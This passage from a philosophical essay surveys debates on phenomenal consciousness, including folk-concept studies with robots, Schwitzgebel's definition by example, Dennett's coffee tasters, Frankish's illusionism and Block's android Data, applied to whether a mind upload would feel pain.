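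The rule against "awareness" and "experience" is a more serious weakness, because those words may name what people have in common. Before atoms were discovered, people would have given different answers about what matter was made of and how it worked, but they would still have been talking about the same stuff. Similarly, people can all use "consciousness" for the fact that they have experiences while holding different theories about what goes on in them. If someone discovered that a bunch of grapes was doing the work of her brain, she would be very surprised, but she would still mean the same thing by saying she was conscious.

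Critch replies that consciousness is almost certainly a physical process. People's descriptions were coherent and seemed to fit real processes in the mind, and everyone could have described the same one. They didn't, which he takes as a sign that they were referring to different things. But someone can refer to a thing while describing only the part of it that strikes her most. It would have helped to ask the person who described the sense of balance whether she would also call a headache conscious. If she would, then balance was her best example of consciousness, or her theory of it, rather than what she meant by the word. Critch does not report asking anything like this.

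### What non-philosophers mean

His critics assume that most people have a concept of experience in the philosophers' sense. Researchers have tried to test this, but they can't simply ask, because people outside universities seldom use the word "consciousness". Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* reports that the word occurs 21,011 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many others are about being awake. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, the young speakers use "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, but "conscious" only once, when a nine-year-old reads a story about a sick rabbit. "Experience" is a common word, but studies of ordinary conversation suggest that people don't usually use it in the philosophers' sense.

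Researchers therefore ask about particular mental states, to see whether other people group them as philosophers do. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, used short stories about a human and a simple robot that did not look human. In one pair of stories, the human or the robot completed the task of picking out a red box from red, blue and green ones and putting it in front of a door. In the other pair, the red box gave the character an electric shock, and the character did not try to move the box again. Participants then rated whether the character saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

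Philosophers tended to say that the robot neither saw red nor felt pain. Other people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. Seeing red and feeling pain are both standard examples of phenomenally conscious states, so someone who thinks that the robot has no experiences should say that it does neither. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. They suggested that people care instead about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Sytsma later dropped this suggestion and proposed that people think of colours as belonging to objects and of pains as belonging to injured parts of the body.

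The result has held up well. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes three confirmations:

- A 2011 study by Sytsma and Machery encouraged participants to reflect before answering, and they still said that the robot saw red.
- The original robot study was one of the 40 that Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy*, selected for a project involving 20 research teams. Ordinary people were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.
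- In 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir added four versions that asked whether the character was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". People gave the robot the first and denied it the second.

The meaning of the result is less clear. A common objection is that participants took "seeing red" to mean picking up information about colour, as a camera does. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) tries to answer it. One group of critics had found that people preferred to say that a robot "detected" or "identified" a colour, but the answers they offered participants were not evenly matched. When Sytsma corrected this, participants were still willing to say that the robot saw colours as well as detecting them. This shows which words people will apply to a robot, but not that they had experience in mind when they used them. Replacing "seeing" with "experiencing" does not remove the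 doubt if the everyday meaning of "experience" is different too.

Wyrwa argues that these studies do not measure what they claim to. To find out whether people recognise a feature common to sights, sounds, smells, moods, images and pains, researchers would have to ask about all of these, and about mental states that lack the feature. If they compare only two states, a difference may reflect something peculiar to one of them. Wyrwa also criticises studies that reached the opposite conclusion. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found that ordinary people do have a concept of qualia, though they think of qualia as physical. Wyrwa objects that Peressini told participants how to understand "experiencer" and "non-experiencer", so they may have been applying a concept they had just learned. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether people without philosophical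 training have the concept.

People use even the word "pain" in different ways. In a 2020 study by Reuter and Sytsma, participants read about wounded soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. Asked about the time of the battle, 70.2 per cent chose the statement that an injured soldier "has pain but does not feel it" over the statement that he has no pain. Most philosophers and pain scientists think an unfelt pain is impossible. If pain is a condition of the body, whether Maria's upload is in pain may depend on what counts as an injury to its artificial hand. But Maria is asking about the feeling of pain, which someone who accepts that a soldier has a pain he doesn't feel seems to distinguish from the pain itself.

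Turing was right that we cannot find out by poll whether a machine thinks, and Maria cannot find out that way whether her upload would feel anything. These studies bear on a narrower claim, that anyone can tell from their own case that phenomenal consciousness exists. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* treats the robot results as a reason to doubt that its existence is obvious. Owesen (2021) is more cautious, arguing in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind* that "what it's like" has a technical meaning in philosophy, so ordinary people's use of the phrase doesn't show that they believe in phenomenal consciousness. But there is no compelling evidence either way, so common sense does not yet favour those who affirm its existence or those who deny it.

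### Definition by example

If few people have a ready-made word for phenomenal consciousness, philosophers need some way to introduce the concept. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, thinks that the usual kinds of definition fail. Nobody can break the concept into simpler ones without begging the question against a rival theory. Its causal role is too controversial to serve as a definition, and synonyms such as "qualia" raise the same disputes. He therefore defines it as someone might define furniture, by listing tables, chairs and lamps as furniture and doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners as things that are not. His main examples are:

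- Positive: seeing this text, feeling a headache, picturing the Eiffel Tower, running "Happy Birthday" through your head, the sudden fear of a near-accident on the road, craving a dessert, dreaming, and the same states in other people.
- Negative: the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fat in your gut, your readiness to say "twenty-four" if someone asks for six times four, a standing intention to have lunch at 11.45, and your brain's response to an image that appears too briefly for you to see.

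Phenomenal consciousness is the feature most obvious to common sense that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. The examples also fit strange concepts, such as being conscious within thirty miles of the Earth's surface, but Schwitzgebel asks readers not to be too clever. Similarly, a teacher can convey "pink" by showing someone cherry blossom and ham, with some red and pale blue things for contrast. The pink examples are all less than six miles wide, but the learner will not ask whether pink things have to be.

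He adds that the concept must leave room for wonder. The definition alone should not settle whether snails are conscious or whether consciousness depends on some physical process, though further research might.

This is a good reply to much of Critch's table. If "consciousness" meant the feeling of being awake, dreams would not be an example, and if it meant the sense of balance or of where one's limbs are, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower would not be. A sense of purpose has little to do with reading a line of text. People who gave these answers could accept Schwitzgebel's list and conclude that they had described one kind of experience, or a theory of experience. But the list does not exclude every rival meaning. Readers attend to most of the examples as they consider them, so the list also fits a narrower concept that covers only the experiences a person is attending to. Schwitzgebel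 acknowledges this and says he means the concept that leaves open whether experience requires attention.

The definition works only if one feature stands out to most people and the positive examples have something important in common. The robot studies cast some doubt on the first condition, but their participants were judging a machine, not sorting examples from their own lives. A better test would be to give people Schwitzgebel's lists and check whether they agree about new cases.

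### Whether the definition is too thin

In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish, an illusionist, accepts Schwitzgebel's definition but denies that it supports realism about phenomenal consciousness. He agrees that headaches, dreams and mental images share a feature that growing fingernails lack. In his view, these states have properties we can detect by introspection, which dispose us to judge, wrongly, that the states are phenomenal in a richer sense. An illusionist can therefore say that consciousness exists in Schwitzgebel's sense. Realists wanted a definition that avoided dubious commitments but still picked out something illusionists deny, and Frankish objects that this one is "not substantive" enough to do that.

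Schwitzgebel argued that "consciousness" cannot mean a disposition to make judgements, since we can wonder whether a snail has experiences although it presumably makes no judgements about them. He is right about the word's meaning, but he also allows that research may show consciousness to be something functional, and Frankish can offer the disposition as a functional theory of consciousness. In *Inflate and Explode* (2020), Schwitzgebel complained that illusionists can deny that consciousness exists only because they first define it as having some dubious property, such as being irreducible to anything physical.

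Frankish's objection succeeds against anyone who wants to refute illusionism with a list of examples. It gives less support to the claim that realists and illusionists are talking about different things. Frankish thinks that Schwitzgebel has picked out exactly what theories of consciousness should explain, and he calls the result a neutral target that both sides can adopt. The two sides disagree about the nature of what the examples share, which they could hardly do unless they were talking about the same examples.

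### The baltad objection

Schwitzgebel's positive and negative examples all come from living human beings. In *Consciousness Semanticism*, Anthis (2022) argues that we can't use such examples to decide whether a computer program is conscious. Suppose someone draws some circles, triangles and squiggly lines, points to one, and calls it a "baltad", a word he has just made up. You can't sort the remaining shapes into baltads and non-baltads, and more examples wouldn't help if he has no definition in mind. You might learn to predict which shapes he would call baltads, but there would be no further fact about which shapes really are baltads.

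Anthis thinks the same is true of consciousness. He doesn't dispute that each of us is pointing at something when she points to her own experience, but he denies that this establishes a property that every other being either has or lacks. He uses the comparison to illustrate his view that consciousness, in this sense, does not exist, but his formal argument for that view does not depend on it.

"Baltad" is unlike most words that people learn from examples. Few parents have a definition of "pink" or "dog" in mind when they teach the word, yet their children later agree with them about new cases because both notice the same similarities. Schwitzgebel gives negative examples as well as positive ones, and he relies on a similarity he expects readers to notice for themselves. So a word isn't useless just because it has no hidden definition.

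Anthis can accept this, because he allows that words such as "bright" pick out rough clusters of things. Everyone agrees that the sun is bright and an ember only slightly so, and nobody thinks there is a deep fact about whether a certain lamp is bright. People stop agreeing when a new case resembles the old ones in some ways but not in others. Maria's upload resembles a person in what it does but not in what it is made of, and we can't tell from Schwitzgebel's lists which of these matters.

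Schwitzgebel could reply that "conscious and made of living tissue" is an artificial concept, like being conscious near the Earth's surface. The obvious concept covers whatever the examples share, and the upload either shares it or does not, even if nobody can find out. People learned the word "gold" from samples that turned out to be a single chemical element. Anthis answers that people could discover whether a lump was gold only after they had decided to use the word for that element. But the decision wasn't arbitrary, since being the same element explained why the samples were alike. Schwitzgebel's reply therefore works for consciousness if the examples have one underlying feature in common. If living tissue and a certain organisation are both present in every example, and each could plausibly be that feature, we can't use the lists of examples to decide between them.

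The objection also applies to many beings other than uploads. Anthis says that being certain of your own consciousness does not settle whether a virus, a program "or even another human" is conscious. Schwitzgebel puts other people's experiences on his list from the start. Anyone who uses the objection to deny that there is a fact about whether the upload feels the hot stove must also explain why there was a fact about whether Maria would have felt it before the operation.

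## The argument that qualia are badly defined

The baltad objection allows that each of us is pointing at something when we point to our own experience. Daniel Dennett doubted that people know what they mean by "qualia" even when they do this. The title of his paper *Quining Qualia* (1988) takes its verb from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, which defines "quine" as resolutely denying the existence or importance of something real or significant. Dennett set out to do this to qualia. He accepted that people have conscious experiences and that these experiences have properties, but he denied that any of these properties is special in the ways that philosophers had thought qualia were.

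### Four traditional properties

According to the tradition Dennett has in mind, qualia are:

- Ineffable: nobody can fully convey in words how coffee tastes to her.
- Intrinsic: the taste is what it is regardless of its connections to anything else, including how she reacts to it.
- Private: no test that other people could carry out would show how it tastes to her.
- Directly apprehensible: she herself knows how it tastes without having to work it out.

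Dennett describes an imaginary wine-tasting machine to help readers tell whether they believe in such properties. Someone pours in a sample, and the machine analyses it and types out "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". If you think such a machine would lack something you have when you taste wine, however well it told wines apart, you believe in qualia in the sense he is attacking. Many people have the same reaction to Maria's upload.

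### The coffee tasters

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn work for Maxwell House, where they make sure the coffee tastes the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, but neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same to him as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perception. He says he would still love the coffee if it tasted to him as it used to.

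Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have risen without his realising it, so he remembers the old coffee as better than it was, much as adults revisiting a childhood classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Or each man may have changed in both ways.

They can tell by introspection how today's cup tastes. To find out whether the taste has changed, they have to compare it with their memory of a cup from six years ago, and their memories may have changed too. Dennett makes the same point with a story about a surgeon. You wake up one morning to find that grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. The surgeon may have switched the signals in your optic nerve, which would invert your colour qualia. Or she may have switched the links through which you compare today's colours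 with the ones you remember, which would leave your qualia unchanged. You would be equally astonished in both cases, and you couldn't tell from your experience which operation you had had.

Other people can help up to a point. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee minutes apart in a blind tasting, we have little reason to trust his comparison across six years. Damage in the nerves from Sanborn's tongue would support his story. But what the men say and do depends on how the coffee tastes to them and how they react to the taste, and behavioural tests measure only the combined effect. They can't distinguish Chase's story from one in which the taste has changed a little and his standards have changed slightly less than he thinks.

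Studying the brain has limits too. Suppose that surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and that he gradually adapts until he passes every test. Scientists then discover that he adapted through changes in the process that compares new tastes with remembered ones. If qualia arise before this comparison, sugar still tastes wrong to Chase, and he has only adjusted his memories to match. If they arise after it, sugar tastes as it did before the surgery. Dennett argues that the physiological facts would fit both accounts, no matter how much scientists learned.

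Chase's wife has a different objection. She tells him not to be silly, because disliking the coffee changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might agree with her and say that if beer still tasted the way his first sip did, he would never have gone on drinking it. Dennett's argument against the traditional idea is roughly this:

1. Either a person's reaction to a taste is part of the quale or it is not.
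2. If it is, the quale changes when the reaction does, so it depends on its relations to other things and is not intrinsic.
3. If it is not, Chase cannot tell by introspection whether the quale has changed, so it is not something he apprehends directly.
4. People's ordinary idea of "the way it tastes" does not settle which of these they mean.
5. So nothing has all the traditional properties, and the ordinary idea is confused.

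The fourth step is a claim about what people have in mind, and Dennett supports it by asking his readers which option they had always intended. He also describes patients with brain damage. One could match and sort colours perfectly but could not name the colours he saw, and did not know that anything was wrong. Another could see details well but said that colours looked "drained out". When Dennett asked philosophers what had happened to such patients' qualia, some gave confident answers that contradicted one another, and others did not know what to say. He calls this an informal sampling, so it is weak evidence about how people in general use the idea.

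Dennett also explains why experiences seem ineffable and private. Spies have identified each other by tearing a Jello box in two and checking whether the halves fit. The torn edge is so complicated that the only practical way to describe the matching shape is to hold up one half and say "the shape that fits this". Similarly, the best way to describe a taste is as whatever makes our own tongues and brains respond that way. Such tastes are private only because one person's responses may differ from another's, and experimenters can test for those differences. An experience that seems simple can also turn out to have parts. The open low string of a guitar may sound like a single note with an indescribable guitar quality. But if you then play the harmonic an octave higher and pluck the open string again, you can hear the harmonic in the note.

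### Whether there must be a fact about the taste

A realist about qualia can reply that Chase's ignorance does not show that there is nothing to know. Someone may be unable to say whether her bedroom wall has faded over ten years, but it either has or has not, and she can still see what colour it is now. Similarly, Chase may know how today's cup tastes and be unsure only how it compares with one from six years ago.

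Dennett anticipates the first half of this reply and asks why there has to be a right answer. In experiments that began in the 1890s, people wore spectacles that made everything look upside down, and after several days they adapted. One could ask whether they had turned their visual field the right way up again or had turned the rest of their minds upside down to match it. Dennett thinks only a naive view of perception would lead anyone to insist on an answer, because a visual field has no right way up apart from how the person is disposed to react to it.

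The spectacles example shows only that a question like the one about Chase can lack an answer. Being upside down is a relation between things, so unsurprisingly nothing remains of it when we ignore how the person reaches, walks and speaks. Realists think the taste of coffee is different. Dennett would say that this assumes tastes are intrinsic, which he questions. But he needs an argument too, because he wants to conclude that qualia do not exist, not merely that nobody has proved they do.

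He is more dismissive of the second half of the reply. People often tell him that, whatever was true in the past, they know how it is with them right now. He answers that such knowledge is empty if nothing follows from it about whether Chase or Sanborn is right. He compares it to Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by putting his hand on top of his head. But Chase can know more than this, since he can tell that the coffee tastes more like the cup beside it than like orange juice, and he could be wrong about that.

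Frankish describes a later example of Dennett's that concerns present experience. Two versions of a picture alternate, with a brief blank between them, and people can watch many alternations without noticing that part of the picture keeps changing colour. If their qualia changed each time, people can miss changes in their own qualia as they happen. If their qualia changed only when they noticed the difference, qualia start to look like products of people's judgements. A realist can accept the first option, as many do, and give up the idea that we can't be wrong about our experiences. This need not damage Chalmers's replacement argument, because he claims only that people would notice large changes in what they are attending to.

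Dennett's argument therefore works against anyone who insists on all four properties, but a realist can avoid it by giving some of them up. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, tries to leave realists with fewer options. He divides phenomenal consciousness into an experience and the person's knowledge of what that experience is like, and argues that four realist accounts of phenomenal consciousness are all incoherent.

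### Qualia without the four properties

Many philosophers say they have only ever used "qualia" to mean how things seem to someone, leaving open whether this is ineffable, intrinsic, private or directly known. *New Essay in Draft* (Schwitzgebel 2016) claims that if we define phenomenal consciousness by example, even philosophers who reject dualism, privacy and infallible self-knowledge should accept that it exists.

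Dennett considers a similar proposal from Sydney Shoemaker, that qualia are the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make experiences similar or different in how they feel. He asks what "phenomenal" means here. It can't include the chemistry of a visual state, because people can't detect that by introspection. But he can detect by introspection that some of his visual states make him think about going to bed, and he asks whether this is a phenomenal feature too. He suspects that anyone who tries to explain why it isn't will end up appealing to the traditional properties of qualia again. He also thinks that redefining the word "qualia" can't save it. A biologist could likewise redefine "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force, to mean DNA, but this would mislead people.

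Frankish (2007), in *Qualia*, a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, turned this suspicion into a dilemma. He distinguished three ideas:

- Classic qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and private.
- Diet qualia are just the subjective feel of an experience, which may have none of those properties.
- Zero qualia are whatever properties of an experience lead a person to judge that it has classic qualia.

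Frankish says he understands classic qualia and zero qualia but not diet qualia. Diet qualia are supposed to be more than zero qualia, because an experience could in principle lead someone to judge that it had a feel without having one. If what is missing in that case is a feel that is intrinsic, ineffable and private, diet qualia are classic qualia. If a defender says that diet qualia only *seem* to have those properties, Frankish asks what this seeming consists in. If it is a disposition to judge that they have them, diet qualia are zero qualia. If it is something more, he asks what. Frankish (2012) concludes in *Quining diet qualia* that nothing phenomenal remains once we take the traditional properties away.

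Paul, a commenter on the post, suggested a case that seems to separate the two. A drug makes a frightened man insist that he is experiencing red, although none of the usual brain processes are taking place. We would probably say that he was mistaken about his experience, not that he had experienced red. Frankish agrees that we might want to distinguish this cause from the usual ones. But even in the usual cases, he would not say that people experience subjective redness unless classic qualia were causing the judgement.

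Someone unconvinced by this can point to examples and say that she knows what a feel is from having headaches. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that "diet qualia" means nothing, but it is less helpful to physicalists who want to explain qualia, because they have to say when an explanation has succeeded. For example, some hold that an experience has a feel when the brain represents that experience to itself. Frankish thinks such theories are plausible only because a creature with a brain like that would *judge* that its experiences had a feel, which explains the judgement but not the feel.

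### Illusionism and the task it takes on

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares phenomenal consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to allow for it, look for a known force that would explain it, or suspect a trick and try to find out how it worked. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third. Illusionists hold that introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of complicated processes in our brains, and that we mistake these processes for simple felt qualities.

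Many physicalists accept that introspection misleads us about whether experiences are private or ineffable. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, because its supporters still think that the phenomenal feel of experience is real. His own strong illusionism denies that experiences have any such feel. He argues that they have only quasi-phenomenal properties, which he earlier called zero qualia. These are ordinary physical properties that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Brown and Papineau question whether illusionists really disagree with physicalists who keep the word "consciousness".

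Illusionists have to explain why almost everyone is convinced that the brain produces felt qualities, but they don't have to explain how it would do so. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. It is close to what Chalmers calls the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think and say that consciousness is so hard to explain. Realists can work on the meta-problem too, since they also need to know where their judgements come from, but only illusionists think that solving it would leave no hard problem.

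Nobody has solved the illusion problem, and Frankish only sketches possible solutions. In one, people have a general idea of a simple inner quality, which may be learned or innate, and apply it when they recognise particular states of their own brains. Someone who sees a tomato thinks "that kind of inner quality", just as a believer at a séance might think "that kind of ectoplasm". On this account, the person looking at the tomato has recognised a real brain state but mistaken it for a simple inner quality. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposes that evolution favoured the illusion because creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in staying alive.

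François Kammerer thinks that such proposals leave out the hardest part. People who learn that two lines in a visual illusion are the same length easily understand how they could still look different, but most of us can barely make sense of the idea that we seem to have experiences and don't. Kammerer's explanation, as Frankish summarises it, is that we have an innate theory of mind on which the world appears to us through experiences, some of which are misleading. On that theory, being misled already involves having an experience, so it is hard to see how experience itself could be the illusion.

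Frankish argues that illusionism is worth pursuing even without a worked-out theory. If a property resists physical explanation and people can detect it only by introspection, an illusion is the simplest explanation. We also can't use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate. This is a good reason to investigate illusionism, but how much it supports that view depends on whether we could be wrong about having experiences at all, which most realists deny.

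Illusionism also fits awkwardly with the claim that "qualia" has no clear meaning, because to deny that something exists we have to know what we are denying. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, is sceptical about illusionism and points out that many problems in this area depend on technical terms such as "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness", which philosophers define in terms of one another. If the terms are empty, saying that experiences lack phenomenal properties is no clearer than saying that they have them. Frankish can reply that the classic definition is clear enough for us to say that nothing fits it. Niikawa, in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, asks why some philosophers find illusionism ridiculous and others do not, and examines the different ways they introduce "phenomenal consciousness", including thought experiments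 and attending to one's own experience.

### Whether an illusion is itself an experience

Searle expressed the most common objection to illusionism when he said that, with consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality". A straight stick can look bent in water, but if it seems to Maria that she is in agony, then surely she is in agony, because an illusion of pain would hurt just as much.

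Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings here. If "it seems to Maria that she is in pain" means that she has an experience that feels like pain, then she has an experience. Illusionists mean that her brain represents her as having a state with a certain feel. It can do this even if no state of hers has that feel, just as a map can show an island that does not exist. The objector may say that such a representation would have to hurt to seem like pain. Illusionists deny this and say that what the representation stands for depends on its causes and effects.

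This reply shows that illusionism does not contradict itself, but it doesn't show that representing a pain in this way would account for what Maria goes through when she burns her hand. Frankish acknowledges that illusionists still have to explain how their account can be true. Many realists think no such explanation could succeed, because they know about their pain more directly than they could know about any theory. Chalmers says that we are acquainted with our experiences with no representation in between. Frankish objects that Maria would still need a representation to think or talk about her pain, and representations can be wrong, so acquaintance could not make her thoughts or statements about it certain. Chalmers and other realists can reply that the experience might be part of her belief and not just cause it, but this is hard to combine with the idea that beliefs are functional states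 of the brain.

The objection also makes illusionism seem to imply that nobody suffers. Frankish (2024) takes seriously the worry that illusionists deny whatever gives consciousness its ethical value, but he holds that they deny only a philosophical account of what pain is. The burn still makes Maria cry out, fills her attention and makes her desperate for the pain to stop.

### Three versions of the question about the upload

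If qualia must have all four traditional properties and Dennett is right that nothing does, Maria's upload has no qualia. But Maria has none either, so their absence is no reason for her to refuse the procedure. Someone who still believes in traditional qualia thinks she could lose them, but if qualia are private, nobody else can find out whether the upload has them.

In the minimal sense, the question is whether the burn seems any way at all to the upload. All the earlier disagreements remain, because Seth and the functionalists can disagree about what can feel pain without assuming that pain is ineffable or intrinsic. The minimal sense makes it easier to accept that Maria had qualia, but it doesn't help decide whether her upload does.

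Illusionists ask whether the upload has states that would lead it to judge that it has qualia. It probably does, since an accurate upload would make the same judgements as Maria. Frankish similarly argues that there is something it is like to be a zombie, in the only sense of "what it is like" that he accepts, because zombies have the same introspective mechanisms as we do. He thinks that people who picture a zombie as dark inside are picturing a creature with different mechanisms. He adds that an inner life like ours requires a complex array of sensory states that a creature can introspect and that affect its thoughts, motives and emotions, so a few beliefs about qualia are not enough. Block's machine, which has a stored reply for every remark, could say that it had qualia, but it has no such states.

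Even on this reading, someone who agrees with Searle can say that a program doesn't judge or represent anything, so it can't be under an illusion. An illusionist who expects the upload to have an inner life therefore has to show that functional organisation is enough for representation, and that a computer running the program has the right organisation. But she no longer has to show that anything more arises once the computer has that organisation.

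The philosopher Georges Rey describes this further thing as a non-computational condition that most people feel sure they meet, although they cannot say what it is or test for it independently. Frankish expects humanlike robots to expose the difficulty, because people will naturally treat them as conscious in the full sense when dealing with them, yet feel sure that they are not when thinking about how engineers built them. He thinks that people may respond by revising or replacing the concept.

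## The argument that some questions about consciousness have no answer

Commander Data, an android in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is the kind of humanlike robot that Frankish expects to trouble people. In one episode, a court has to decide whether someone may switch Data off and take him apart without knowing how to reassemble him. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) uses Data to argue that we have no idea how to find out whether such a being is conscious. Some philosophers think this is because the question has no answer.

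### An android on trial

Block changes the example slightly. His Data has states that interact with one another, with inputs and with behaviour in all the ways that common sense recognises. For example, whatever plays the role of pain in him makes him moan. He need not obey laws that only psychologists know about. His brain is made of silicon chips, and the only properties it shares with ours are ones that mindless things such as toasters also have.

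Data's behaviour is a reason to think he is conscious, but other discoveries could cancel it. Suppose the state that makes him moan turned out to be one that regulates the pituitary gland in humans and that we never feel. We would then have much less reason to think he is in pain. Finding silicon chips in Data doesn't cancel the reason in this way, because chips have no such unfelt role in human brains. Block thinks that neither Data's behaviour nor the material he is made of justifies a conclusion about whether he feels anything. He adds that we can't even describe a discovery that would justify one, but he admits that he has no real argument for this last claim and that future science might prove it wrong.

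Two tests that look promising would not settle whether Data is conscious. If you connected your brain to Data's and saw through his eyes, your own brain might be supplying whatever his lacked. Researchers could instead check whether Data obeys the laws of human experience. In every human sense, for example, how strong a stimulus seems is proportional to its physical strength raised to a fixed power. If Data's judgements broke this law, researchers would need to know whether it applies to all conscious beings or only to human brains, and they couldn't know that without already knowing whether beings like Data are conscious.

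Maria's upload would do better on the second test because it copies her neurons, so it should follow the same power law she did. But its hardware would still differ from a brain in many other ways, and nobody would know which of them mattered.

Block thinks this is most awkward for people like him, who hold that consciousness is real and also expect it to have a scientific nature. If Data and humans are both conscious, such people would expect them to share a single underlying property, and they don't seem to. Perhaps consciousness is the property of having *either* our kind of brain *or* Data's kind of circuits, or perhaps it is just the organisation he shares with us. Block argues that we could have no good reason to believe either proposal, though he doesn't claim that they are false. We accept that water is H₂O because this explains other facts, such as why ice floats, but "either-or"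 identities rarely explain anything. Molten glass hardens without forming a lattice, and scientists treat this as a different process from freezing instead of saying that freezing is either process.

Block's "harder problem of consciousness" is the discomfort of holding that Data may well be conscious while the only scientific account we could have reason to accept implies that he isn't. This problem is about other minds, whereas Chalmers's hard problem could puzzle someone who had never thought about other people.

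Part of the case is weaker when applied to uploads. Block objects that if pain were only the role common sense gives it, its less familiar effects would be unexplained. If psychologists discovered that pain made sounds seem higher, for example, that role would not explain why. A functionalist who ties pain to the organisation of neurons doesn't have this difficulty, because that organisation would produce the unfamiliar effects too. But she still has no experiment that favours organisation over living tissue.

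### Two properties that always occur together

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. He is a physicalist, so he thinks pain is some physical or functional property. To find out which, researchers look for a property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they aren't. This rules out many candidates, such as activity that occurs only in stabbing pains, because people report other pains without it.

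Suppose researchers find a physical property, P, that passes. P brings with it a certain pattern of causes and effects, S, so every human with P also has S, and S passes too. There will be many such patterns, one for each level of detail at which scientists can describe a brain. Even a "silicon doppelganger" with S but not P can't settle which of the two is pain by reporting what it feels. If someone pricks it with a pin, it will say that it is in pain, but this report, like Dave's, is inconclusive, because it is true if pain is S and doesn't report pain if pain is P.

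The same problem could arise among humans. Suppose that men's and women's brains turned out to use different arrangements of neurons to perform the same pain computations. Papineau says that women could still take one another's reports at face value, but they could no longer assume that men meant the same thing by "pain".

Papineau denies that the doppelganger has a pain, or a lack of pain, that we can't detect. He borrows a comparison from Block about an Arctic people's word for whale oil. Someone introduces a petroleum product that looks the same and does the same jobs. If the old word referred to a substance with a certain chemistry or origin, it doesn't apply to the new product. If it referred to anything with the right look and use, it does. Probably nothing in the way people had used the word settled which was right. If so, no chemist could discover whether the new product was "whale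 oil". Papineau calls the concept of pain vague, but he notes that it is not quite like "bald", where the unsettled question is where to draw a line on a scale. "Pain" is semantically indeterminate because it is unsettled which kind of property the word refers to.

Papineau says that a question may have an answer even if nobody can find it, so he argues instead from how he thinks the concept works. We think about a pain by having or imagining one and thinking, in effect, "*that* experience". We use the concept to keep track of such experiences in human beings. P and S sort human beings in exactly the same way, so nothing about this use makes the concept refer to one rather than the other.

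Most people will feel that this misses the point, because they want to know whether the doppelganger is in pain, not how to use a word. Papineau replies that they are imagining pain as something beyond P and S that the doppelganger either has or lacks. If physicalism is true, there is no such thing. They are like someone who knows the new oil's origin, chemistry, look and use, and still asks whether it is really whale oil.

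Block answers that people can end a dispute about oil by coining a phrase. If they agree to call anything with the right look and use "oily stuff", the petroleum product is oily stuff and no question remains. But if we coin a new word for consciousness and stipulate that it doesn't cover Data, we can still ask whether what goes on in him feels the same as what goes on in us.

Block is right that we would go on asking. But Papineau predicts this too, because he thinks it is almost impossible to stop picturing consciousness as an extra ingredient. He can also say that "feels the same" has the same two possible readings as "pain". Block has to hold that "feels" picks out only one of the two properties, although everything we have securely applied it to has both. That is possible, since a word may refer to whichever property makes its examples alike. But Block also thinks we can't describe any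 evidence that would tell us which property that is, and this makes his position harder to defend.

### Caloric, stars and atoms

In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau argue that indeterminate words are common and usually harmless. They discuss the dispute between illusionists and physicalists who believe in consciousness. Both sides think everything concrete is physical, but illusionists don't think anyone is conscious.

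Illusionists and their opponents can each point to a precedent. Illusionists can cite caloric, which physicists stopped believing in when they learned that there was no such fluid. Their opponents can cite the stars, which astronomers once thought were fixed in spheres that carried them round the earth. When astronomers learned that there were no spheres, they gave up that belief but still believed in stars. Brown and Papineau think that, in both cases, earlier usage left scientists free either to deny that the thing existed or to give up only the mistaken belief about it. Astronomers could therefore have announced that there were no stars, only distant sources of light. On this view, we can't explain the difference by saying that "caloric" meant a fluid while "star" never meant something fixed in a sphere.

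They also explain why people leave meanings unfinished. A word needs some information built into it, or it won't refer to anything in particular. Someone who points at a shoe and says "that" might mean the shoe, its style or the leather. But if all our beliefs about a thing were part of the word's meaning, one false belief would leave the word referring to nothing. Between these extremes, it doesn't matter how much information the meaning includes, as long as it is true. For example, chemists don't have to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, because all atoms have nuclei. They would have to decide only if they discovered that the particles they call atoms had none.

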